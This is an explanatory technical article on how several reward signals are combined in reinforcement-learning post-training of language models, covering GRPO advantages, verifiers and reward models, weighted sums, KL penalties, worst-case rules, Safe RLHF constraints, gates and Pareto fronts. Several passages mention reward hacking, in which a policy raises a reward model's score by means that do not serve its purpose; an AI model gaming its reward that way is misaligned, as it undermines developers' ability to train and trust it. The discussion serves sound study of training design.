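# How combining several reward signals across domains shapes what a model learns to do

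## What happens when one training run has several rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They often include many kinds of task in a single run. A mathematics problem, a programming exercise and a request for a short story must be scored differently, but all the scores adjust the same model parameters. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek describes such a run in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). One stage of reinforcement learning covers reasoning problems, agent tasks (in which the model works with tools over many steps) and general requests, with different rewards for different prompts.

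How developers combine the rewards affects which abilities improve and which stall. This effect is easy to overlook because every combination produces a single adjustment to the model's parameters.

### From a score to an update

In reinforcement learning the language model is the *policy*. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the tokens before it:

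$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training changes. A *reward signal* $r(x,y)$ is a number that scores an answer to a prompt, and the aim is to raise the average reward of the answers that the policy itself produces:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The reward often comes from something like a compiler, which has no useful derivative, so ordinary calculus cannot run backwards through it. The *policy gradient* gets round this. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and with that substitution the direction of steepest increase in $J$ becomes

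$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer $y$ more likely, and the reward only multiplies it. A training step samples some answers, scores them, and moves the parameters along each answer's direction in proportion to its score. The reward must therefore express everything a developer wants the model to learn from an answer as a single number.

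Raw rewards make a poor multiplier. If every answer scores between 90 and 100, every sampled answer gets a strong push upwards, the worst included, and the differences that matter drown in sampling noise. The remedy is the *advantage*, how much better an answer scored than expected:

$$A(x,y)=r(x,y)-b(x)$$

Here $b(x)$ is a baseline, ideally the average reward the current policy earns on that prompt. Answers with rewards above the baseline become more likely, and those with rewards below it become less likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that subtracting the baseline reduces the gradient's variance without changing its expected value. The expected value stays the same because the probabilities of all answers sum to one, so the extra term averages out to zero.

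An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates the baseline with a second trained network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the answers serve as each other's baseline:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},\qquad \bar r=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j,\qquad s^2=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2$$

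Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

If a model gives four answers to one mathematics problem and only one is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If three of the four are correct, each correct answer gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes no reward-driven update.

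(The exact values depend on a convention. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the standard deviation turns +1.73 and −0.58 into +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this among the choices that affect the estimate, and its version of the formula also has a small constant in the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero.)

Two features of GRPO are important when there are several rewards. In the basic version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so a low score for untidy formatting also pushes down the tokens of a good argument. GRPO also compares answers only within one prompt, so it makes no difference if one domain's rewards run higher on average than another's. Differences in the spread of rewards do affect the advantages unless they are divided by the standard deviation. That division also gives more weight to prompts on which the answers barely differ, as the textbook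 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the group mean from the reward without dividing, so a reward with a wider spread produces larger advantages.

### Where the scores come from

A *verifiable reward* comes from checking an answer against a reference, a rule or a test. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write the usual case as

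$$r_{\text{ver}}(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{ans}(y)\equiv a(x)\big]$$

which equals 1 if the final answer in $y$ is equivalent to the reference answer $a(x)$, and 0 otherwise. For code, a compiler and a set of test cases do the same job. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used rules of this sort wherever it could, on the ground that they resist manipulation.

Nobody can check a short story that way. For such prompts developers train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores whole answers without a reference. Its training data are pairs of answers in which human raters preferred one, $y_w$, to the other, $y_l$. The standard recipe fits the scores $r_\phi$ so that

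$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two scores enters this formula, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, and nothing ties the size of its scores to the 0 and 1 of a verifier. This becomes a practical nuisance as soon as both appear in one run. When Yin and colleagues combined them, they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale.

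A reward can be verifiable even when a neural network helps compute it. For questions gathered from the web, Yin and colleagues used a small language model to compare the final answer with a reference, which makes the reward verifiable. The reward for DeepSeek-V3.2's general prompts is closer to borderline, because a language model grades the answers but each prompt has its own written rubric.

Reward models are the more fragile source. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the account of DeepSeek's first widely known reasoning model, the company gives its reason for keeping neural reward models away from reasoning tasks: in large-scale training they proved open to *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises the score by means that do not serve the score's purpose. The usual guard is a penalty for drifting too far from a *reference model*, typically a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement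 learning:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over answers that the policy produces. It grows very large when the policy favours answers to which the reference model assigns almost no probability. Penalising it therefore discourages the degenerate text that a flawed reward model may overrate, as Wang and colleagues explain. Older PPO pipelines subtract this penalty from the reward, while GRPO keeps it as a separate term in the loss, so it does not enter the advantage.

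The penalty coefficient $\beta$ was 0.04 in DeepSeekMath, 0.001 in DeepSeek-R1, and zero in the experiments of Yin and colleagues. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. With DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek found that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. The penalty therefore behaves like another objective in the run, pulling the model towards its earlier behaviour, and its strength can differ between domains.

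### Two kinds of sum

A training run can have several rewards in two different ways. A developer can score the same answer for correctness, format, length and safety, or use different rewards for different prompts, such as a verifier for mathematics and a reward model for chat.

With several rewards on one answer, the common practice, according to Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, is to add them up, with or without weights, and to feed the total into GRPO as if it were a single reward:

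$$r_{\text{sum}}=w_1r_1+\dots+w_nr_n$$

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the purely reinforcement-trained precursor of DeepSeek-R1, added an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. Even this mild-looking sum changes what an answer teaches. Suppose that, in the example of four answers, the correct one and one of the wrong ones are properly formatted, and that each reward is worth one point:

| Answer | Correct | Format | Advantage from correctness alone | Sum | Advantage from the sum |
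|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | +1.73 | 2 | +1.51 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.30 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.90 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.90 |

Answer B is wrong, but the update under the summed reward still makes it more likely because it is well formatted. So for a while, the run reinforces some incorrect mathematics. This may be acceptable, since a model that cannot yet produce a readable final answer has to learn the format somehow. The effect fades once every answer is well formatted, because a reward that is the same for every answer in the group cancels out when the answers are compared.

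Different rewards on different prompts look more innocent, since no answer receives conflicting scores. The second reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 contains both arrangements, and *DeepSeek-R1* writes the whole as one line:

$$\text{Reward}=\text{Reward}_{\text{reasoning}}+\text{Reward}_{\text{general}}+\text{Reward}_{\text{language}}$$

Not every answer receives all three rewards, although a literal reading would suggest it. According to the accompanying description, reasoning prompts get rule-based rewards, general prompts get a reward model's score plus a format reward, and both get a reward for writing in the intended language. Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the matching reward model scores it, so helpfulness and safety scores are not added together on the same answer. A developer can therefore choose whether to add the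 reward for a quality to other rewards on each answer or to apply it only to certain prompts.

Both routes lead to one sum. Leave aside the KL term, the averaging over tokens and the clipping rule that GRPO inherits from PPO (which switches off the push on a token once its probability has moved too far in the favoured direction). For a batch of $B$ prompts with $G$ answers each, the update is then

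$$g=\frac{1}{BG}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{G}A_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x_i)$$

If each answer carries several weighted rewards, the advantage is itself a sum, because the mean of a total is the total of the means:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\sum_{k}w_k\big(r_k^{(ij)}-\mu_k^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mu_k^{(i)}$ is the group's average on reward $k$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the group's total rewards. If instead the prompts come from several domains, one can sort the outer sum by domain. Writing $p_d$ for the fraction of prompts from domain $d$, and $g_d$ for the average contribution of one such prompt,

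$$g=\sum_{d}p_d\,g_d$$

In both cases a single vector $g$ changes a single set of parameters, but rewards can cancel at different stages. Rewards on the same answer are combined as plain numbers, so if a bonus for correctness exactly offsets a penalty for length, the advantage is zero and the answer contributes nothing to the update. Rewards on different prompts are combined only as gradients, which are vectors with one entry per model parameter. A mathematics gradient and a chat gradient may point in unrelated directions and both take effect almost fully, or they may oppose each other on the parameters that both tasks rely on. The reward formulas alone are not enough to predict which will happen.

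### Fronts and effort

When objectives conflict, a run can end with any of many defensible policies, and terms from multi-objective optimisation help to compare them. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) defines one policy as *Pareto-dominating* another if its expected reward is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes that no available alternative dominates, so moving along it improves one objective only by worsening another.

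Yin and colleagues' experiments give a two-objective example. They trained the same four-billion-parameter model in eight ways and measured, among other things, accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems and win rate in open-ended conversation. Training on mathematics prompts with a verifier gave 79.8% accuracy in mathematics and a 29.9% win rate in conversation. Replacing half of those prompts with chat prompts scored by a reward model gave 81.0% and 46.5%, which dominates the first run because both scores are higher. Training on chat prompts alone gave 79.2% and 61.2%. Neither of these last two runs dominates the other, and together they form the Pareto front among the eight runs on these two measures. Their mathematics scores differ by only nine problems out of 500, however, so the conclusion that neither dominates is tentative.

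A front describes where runs end up. To explain why they end up there, one needs to know how much of the training went to each domain, and counting prompts is a bad way to find out. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, sampled several tasks with equal probability and found that the tasks with the largest gradients still dominated the average. *Effort*, from here on, therefore means *update share*, the fraction of a training update that comes from one domain. In the notation above, a reasonable measure is

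$$s_d=\frac{\lVert p_d\,g_d\rVert}{\sum_{e}\lVert p_e\,g_e\rVert}$$

This accounting is rough because it counts the lengths of the contributions and ignores how far they cancel. It also doesn't measure how much each task improves. Wu and colleagues found that a task could take a large share of the update and improve very little. When several rewards score the same answer, the counterpart of update share is a reward's *effective weight*, which is its actual influence on the update rather than the weight the developer set.

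Developers set effort at five points, often without meaning to. The first is the combining rule, which determines whether rewards are added, with what weights, or whether one counts only after another reaches a threshold. Normalisation then rescales the result. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, warns that when GRPO normalises a weighted sum, high-variance components can dominate it regardless of the weights. Liu and colleagues show that quite different reward combinations can produce identical advantages. Batch composition sets $p_d$, so if a developer simply merges datasets, their sizes determine it.

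The schedule determines when each reward is used. DeepSeek-R1's second stage ran for 1,700 steps, and its general prompts and preference rewards appeared only in the last 400, because training on them for longer seemed to lead to reward hacking. Finally, developers choose whether the domains share a training run. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek first trained a separate *specialist* for each domain, used the specialists to generate training data for one model, and then ran reinforcement learning on the mixture of domains. Other developers merge specialists by multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to match the relevant specialist on each.

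## Rules for combining several rewards into one number

*Scalarisation* is any rule that turns several rewards into the single number that training maximises. A developer can apply such a rule $f$ to the scores of each answer, so that training maximises the average of the combined score, or to the average scores of the whole policy:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(r_1,\dots,r_n)\big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad f\big(\mathbb{E}[r_1],\dots,\mathbb{E}[r_n]\big)$$

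For a weighted sum the two expressions are equal, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For nonlinear rules they usually differ, so the same formula can lead to very different behaviour depending on which expression is used. Research on these choices is called multi-objective reinforcement learning. Surveys include *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* by Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), which sorts methods partly by their scalarisation function and partly by the type of policy, and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* by Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021).

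A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose a user asks a question that would be dangerous to answer in full, and the model has three possible answers. A frank answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and a guarded answer that gives part of the information scores 0.4 on both.

### The weighted sum

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls the weighted sum, $R(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y)$ with no negative weights, the dominant workaround for training language models on several rewards. One attraction is that, if all the weights are positive, a policy that maximises the average of $R$ is Pareto optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher average $R$.

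The weights set how much of one reward makes up for a loss of another. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on training search agents, uses F1 as the main reward, which measures how well the final answer overlaps with a reference answer, and adds a bonus for progress in retrieving the right documents. Both run from 0 to 1, and the bonus has a weight of 0.25, so an answer with an F1 of 1 always outranks one with an F1 of 0. This weight was chosen after several were tested on 3,840 saved attempts to measure how often the bonus reversed the order of two attempts at the same question or flipped the sign of an advantage. The bonus can still reverse the order when F1 scores are closer. For example, an F1 of 0.6 with full retrieval progress scores 0.85 and beats an F1 of 0.8 with none.

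In the three-answer example, let helpfulness have weight $w$ and harmlessness have weight $1-w$. The frank answer scores $w$, the refusal scores $1-w$, and the guarded answer scores 0.4 whatever the weights. At least one of $w$ and $1-w$ is 0.5 or more, so no weighted sum ranks the guarded answer first, even though neither other answer dominates it.

On a graph with one reward on each axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the sum means moving that line outwards, at the same slope, to the last available point it touches. The guarded answer lies behind the line that joins the other two. If it had scored (0.6, 0.6), it would have been in front of that line and had the highest weighted sum for every $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

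Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, show geometrically that weighted sums reach every part of the Pareto front only if the front has no dents. They also explain why, even on fronts without dents, evenly spaced weights tend to produce unevenly spaced outcomes. In the example, which is an extreme case, the top-scoring response switches from the refusal to the frank answer as $w$ passes 0.5, so a developer can't get a compromise by adjusting the weight. *SURF* (2026) addresses the spacing problem by adjusting the weight to move along the front at an even pace.

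### Tossing a coin between answers

So far the example has compared single answers, but a policy can divide its probability among them. Write $J(\pi)$ for the list of average rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns. A policy that follows $\pi$ with probability $t$ and $\pi'$ otherwise earns

$$t\,J(\pi)+(1-t)\,J(\pi')$$

Varying $t$ gives every point on the line segment between the two outcomes. The set of attainable average rewards is therefore *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Because the set is convex, for every point on its front there is some weighted sum of the rewards on which no other point scores higher.

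A policy that gives the frank answer half the time and the refusal half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the guarded answer's (0.4, 0.4). Judged by averages, then, the weighted sum overlooks nothing. But no user receives an average. Half of the users get dangerous information and the other half get no help, and no single answer is good at both. If the developer wants every answer to be acceptable on both counts, average helpfulness and average harmlessness are the wrong quantities to look at, and no choice of weights repairs that. (With equal weights the sum doesn't even favour the mixture. Always answering frankly and always refusing also score 0.5.)

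The convexity argument also requires that the mixed policy be available. For one prompt, a language model can implement it by using the first sampled token to choose randomly between the two behaviours. Across many prompts and domains, the same parameters have to produce both behaviours, and if these compete for capacity, there may be no parameter setting that produces the mixture.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a two-layer linear network that predicts several quantities from the same input. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, the network can fit every task as well as a linear model can, so there is no trade-off. A narrower layer creates trade-offs between tasks. The attainable results then form several curved surfaces that meet in valleys, and a balanced, Pareto-optimal solution can lie in a valley that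 no choice of task weights reaches.

One test of this used three torque-prediction tasks from a robotics dataset and a network with a hidden layer of width one. With 100,000 random weightings of the tasks, the solutions clustered where the network did well on only one or two of them. Two specialised multi-objective optimisers found balanced solutions. Choosing at random between two networks makes the set of achievable results convex, but requires keeping both networks.

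It is unclear how far this carries over to language models, because the proofs cover only linear networks at two extreme widths and the tasks are regressions. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that simply adding the task losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat complex multi-task optimisers in popular supervised and reinforcement learning settings. Hu and colleagues don't dispute results of this kind, but argue that the existing theory, which assumes convexity, fails to explain them. The valleys occur in small models, but nobody has shown that they make a large language model perform worse.

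### What the KL penalty does to a sum

The penalty for drifting from a reference model changes which policy is best. For one prompt, the problem is to choose probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

subject to $\sum_y\pi(y)=1$. Attach a multiplier $\mu$ to that condition and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

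$$R(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)-\mu=0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ leaves a factor that is the same for every answer, and the condition that probabilities sum to one fixes it:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k r_k(y)\Big)$$

The objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, so this is the only maximum. With equal weights the three answers have sums of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and the formula gives these probabilities:

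| Reference probabilities | $\beta$ | Frank | Refusal | Guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 1 | 34% | 34% | 31% |
| equal | 0.1 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| equal | 0.04 | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.1 | 32% | 32% | 36% |

The penalty makes the optimum a spread of answers instead of a single winner, and it settles the tie between the frank answer and the refusal. The guarded answer survives at a moderate $\beta$ and nearly vanishes at 0.04, the coefficient in DeepSeekMath. If the reference model already favours it strongly enough, as in the last row, it remains the most likely answer even though no weighted sum ranks it first. A compromise can therefore come from the earlier training that the penalty preserves rather than from the rewards. (Real runs stop well short of this optimum, and dividing rewards by a group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the target.)

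### Transforming rewards before adding them

The exponential of a sum is a product, so each reward multiplies an answer's probability by its own factor, $\exp(w_kr_k/\beta)$. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) start from this fact and ask which factors a developer would want. They propose aiming for the reference model's distribution, reweighted by the probability that an answer is good in every respect. This requires the combined reward to equal the logarithm of that probability.

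A reward model trained on preferences supplies the probability almost directly. If "good" means that raters would prefer the answer to some reference answer, the chance of it is $\sigma(r_k-r_k^{\text{ref}})$, where $r_k^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's score. If the judgements on the different qualities are also independent once the prompt and answer are fixed, the probabilities multiply, their logarithms add, and the rule is

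$$R(x,y)=\sum_k\log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Far below the reference, the transformed reward rises linearly with the raw reward. Above the reference, it levels off towards zero, so excellence in one quality can't make up for failure in another.

In the paper's worked example, one answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two qualities, while another beats it with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. The raw reward sums are equal, so training on them would not shift the odds between the two answers. Summing the transformed rewards amounts to comparing $0.9\times0.9$ with $0.45\times0.99$, which shifts the odds towards the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8 (at a KL coefficient of 1). If we read the scores in the three-answer example as probabilities of being good, their products are 0, 0 and 0.16, so the guarded answer wins.

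To test the rule, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless. They counted an answer as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. They tried nine weights for the weighted sum and kept the best, which made the comparison reasonably fair. The transformed sum still won more often, and its answers had more balanced scores. The gap was much wider for policies that had moved far from the starting model, but there the transform was also limiting reward hacking. Policies that had moved only a little give cleaner evidence for the combining rule itself, because the transformed sum was already ahead when hacking was slight.

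The rule needs a sensible reference score for every prompt. For harmlessness, a stock refusal can provide it. For helpfulness, the researchers sampled 64 answers per prompt and trained a model to estimate a high quantile of the scores. The choice of references now sets the balance between the two qualities, as weights did before, because a lower reference for one quality saturates it sooner and shifts the emphasis to the other. When they applied the log-sigmoid without centring on a reference, results were worse than with the raw reward. The independence assumption can also fail, for example if a rater misreads an answer and so misjudges both its helpfulness and its harmlessness. The derivation also doesn't fit a verifier that returns exactly 0 or 1, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A developer who combines such a verifier with learned rewards has to choose a floor above zero,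 which acts as another hidden weight.

### Worst-case rules

A blunter way to stop one quality from paying for another is to count only the lowest score:

$$R(x,y)=\min_k r_k(x,y)$$

The three answers then score 0, 0 and 0.4. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta=0.1$, the guarded answer's share of the KL-regularised optimum rises from 16% under the weighted sum to 96%. The *Chebyshev* rule is a more adjustable relative. It sets an ideal score $z_k$ for each reward and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

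$$\min_y\;\max_k\;w_k\big(z_k-r_k(x,y)\big)$$

With the ideal at (1, 1) and weights that add up to one, the guarded answer is selected whenever the weight on helpfulness is between 0.375 and 0.625, so points in a dent can now be selected.

Taking the minimum of the average rewards, however, again favours the coin toss. The coin toss averages (0.5, 0.5), so its minimum is 0.5, while the guarded answer's is only 0.4. According to *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), maximising the worst average is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum with suitably chosen weights, which in this example are one half each. A developer who wants balanced answers has to take the minimum for each answer separately.

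Worst-case rules treat scores of (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9) as tied, although the second pair is better. An outcome that wins such a tie may be only what *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) calls *weakly* Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome improves on it in every objective at once. Adding a small weighted sum of the rewards to the minimum breaks the tie. Scale is a more awkward problem. Adding ten points to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks outcomes, but it can change which reward is the lowest. When the reward model's zero point is arbitrary, the minimum of its raw score and a verifier's result means very little.

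Between the sum and the minimum lies a family of rules that *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses for language models, the weighted $p$-norm:

$$R_p=\Big(\sum_k w_k\,r_k^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

At $p=1$ this is the weighted sum, and lower values of $p$ put more emphasis on the weakest score. With equal weights, the guarded answer ranks first when $p$ is below about 0.76. The paper also gives an algorithm that needs almost no training if developers already have the best policy for each separate reward.

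Most other recent work on nonlinear scalarisation comes from general reinforcement learning and applies the nonlinear function to average returns. *AETDICE* (2026) motivates this by noting that linear sums can't capture fairness or balance, and adds that concave functions of average returns stay tractable under suitable conditions. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a statistical problem with these functions, which is that the gradient estimate is biased even when the estimates of the averages are unbiased. Taking the minimum of two averages shows how bias arises. If both true averages are 0.5 and the estimates are noisy, the smaller estimate is below 0.5 on average.

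*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that every nonlinear variant tested inside PPO conflicted with the clipping rule and degraded performance, including one that replaced the weighted sum of the per-objective losses with a smooth maximum. Taking a minimum or $p$-norm of each answer's own scores avoids this problem because it changes only the reward, not PPO's loss.

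### Constraints and gates

Sometimes a developer wants as much of one quality as possible, provided that another stays above a minimum. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set such a minimum for harmlessness. They train one model to score helpfulness, $r$, and another to score harm as a cost, $c$. The cost model learns from safety labels as well as comparisons, so zero separates harmful answers, which have positive costs, from harmless ones, which have negative costs.

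Ideally every answer would have a cost of zero or less. That is hard to guarantee for every answer a model might give, so Dai and colleagues constrain the average instead, with a safety margin $d$:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c]+d\le 0$$

The *Lagrangian method* turns the constraint into a penalty whose weight $\lambda$ adjusts itself:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big[-\mathbb{E}[r]+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c]+d\big)\Big]$$

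Training alternates between a policy step towards a higher $r-\lambda c$ and an update to $\lambda$, which rises if the average cost is above the limit and falls if it is below. At each policy step, the model therefore trains on an ordinary weighted sum, with a weight set by these updates rather than chosen by the developer, who sets only the limit.

Dai and colleagues compared this adaptive weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, starting from Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter chat model. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the adaptive weight, as judged by GPT-4. This is decent evidence that an adaptive weight is easier to get right than a fixed one, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight would work, because there may be a good value between the ones they tried. Over three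 rounds of the full procedure, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, but later rounds also added new adversarial prompts and fresh human labels, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the constraint.

If a safety constraint applies only to the average, individual answers can still be unsafe. Suppose harmlessness must be at least 0.4. If every answer must meet that limit, the frank answer is ruled out and the guarded one is the most helpful that remains. If only the average must meet it, the best policy is to answer frankly 60% of the time and refuse 40% of the time. Average helpfulness is then 0.6 and average harmlessness is exactly 0.4, but 60% of the answers are dangerous. A stricter limit lowers that share but still doesn't constrain any individual answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods meant to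 address this. One requires the safety condition to hold with high confidence, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs.

A *gate* applies a threshold to each answer. It pays one reward only if another is high enough:

$$R(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\big[r_{\text{harmless}}\ge\tau\big]\;r_{\text{helpful}}$$

With $\tau=0.4$, the frank answer fails the gate, the refusal passes but earns nothing, and the guarded answer wins with 0.4. The details matter a great deal here. If the developer instead pays for helpfulness unconditionally and gates only a harmlessness bonus on it,

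$$R(x,y)=r_{\text{helpful}}+\mathbf{1}\big[r_{\text{helpful}}\ge\tau\big]\;r_{\text{harmless}}$$

then the frank answer scores 1 and the guarded answer 0.8, and the dangerous answer is back on top. Gates suit cases with a clear order of priority, such as paying for brevity only when an answer is correct.

Their weakness is the abrupt change in reward at the threshold. Under the first formula, an answer with a harmlessness score of 0.39 gets the same reward as one with a score of zero, and an answer far above the threshold gets no more for its harmlessness than one that barely passes. If every sampled answer to a prompt fails the gate, that prompt gives GRPO no training signal.

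### Whether one number is enough

An older dispute about reinforcement learning underlies these rules. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that maximising reward, expressed as a single number, can account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They grant that agents have many objectives, but hold that one number can represent weighted combinations of them, as well as attitudes to risk. They regard methods built for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

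In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) answer the argument about generality by saying that a single reward is the special case, since a method for any number of rewards also handles one, but a method for one doesn't handle several. They point to solutions that weighted sums can't reach, and to strict priorities, where no amount of a lesser good makes up for a loss of a greater one. They add that an agent that keeps the component rewards can adapt quickly when its goals change, while one that has seen only the combined number lacks the information to do so.

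In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider rules that rank policies by their average returns on several rewards. They prove that a single *Markovian* reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can produce the same ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out maximising the worst average, strict priority, and maximising one average subject to a threshold on another. They also show that Markovian rewards can't express ordinary risk aversion, which is evidence against part of what Silver and colleagues claim.

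Skalse and Abate note that some scalar reward can always make a single chosen policy optimal, provided the policy is deterministic and doesn't change over time. They ask for a reward that ranks all policies correctly because training rarely finds the optimum, so the order of the imperfect policies it does find also matters. The search-agent reward from *Beyond Outcome Rewards* puts correctness first when scoring individual answers, but not always when ranking policies. If F1 is always 0 or 1, a bonus of at most 0.25 never lifts a wrong answer above a right one. Yet a policy that is right 60% of the time and earns no bonus averages 0.60, while one that is right 50% of the time and always earns the full bonus averages 0.75.

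The theorem restricts language models less than it might seem to. As a model writes an answer, its state includes the prompt and every token so far, so a reward given at the last token can be any function of the complete answer. Minimums, gates and log-sigmoid transforms of an answer's own scores are therefore all ordinary scalar rewards, and Silver and colleagues' position holds up well for anything a grader can judge from one answer.

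A fixed score for each answer works poorly for goals about the policy as a whole, which are common in training across domains. Suppose a developer wants accuracy to stay above 60% in every domain. No fixed score for a single mathematics answer can express that goal, because the answer carries no information about how the model is doing in code or conversation. The developer has to measure the averages during training and adjust the reward weights in response, as Dai and colleagues do with $\lambda$.

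## Finding and measuring trade-offs between objectives

A developer who changes reward weights needs to know how much performance on some objectives will fall as others improve. The Pareto front shows these trade-offs, but nobody can calculate it for a language model. Developers have to estimate it by training models, scoring them on every objective and discarding those that another model dominates.

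### Tracing a front

The most direct way to measure trade-offs is to choose a set of weight vectors, run reinforcement learning once for each, and plot the results. With weights in steps of 0.1, two rewards require 11 runs, three require 66 and five require 1,001. Even then, weighted sums can miss parts of the Pareto front (see the previous section).

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, cut the cost to one run per reward. They start from a shared pretrained model, train one copy on each of $n$ rewards, and average the resulting parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ with coefficients that sum to one:

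$$\theta(\lambda)=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$$

Every choice of $\lambda$ gives another model without further training, so tracing the front takes only evaluation. Averaging two neural networks could easily produce one that does nothing well. The method relies on the following condition for every reward $k$, where $R_k(\theta)$ is the average reward that a model with parameters $\theta$ earns:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\ \ge\ \sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

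The right-hand side is the result a developer would get by tossing a weighted coin to decide which copy answers each prompt. The averaged model has to do at least that well.

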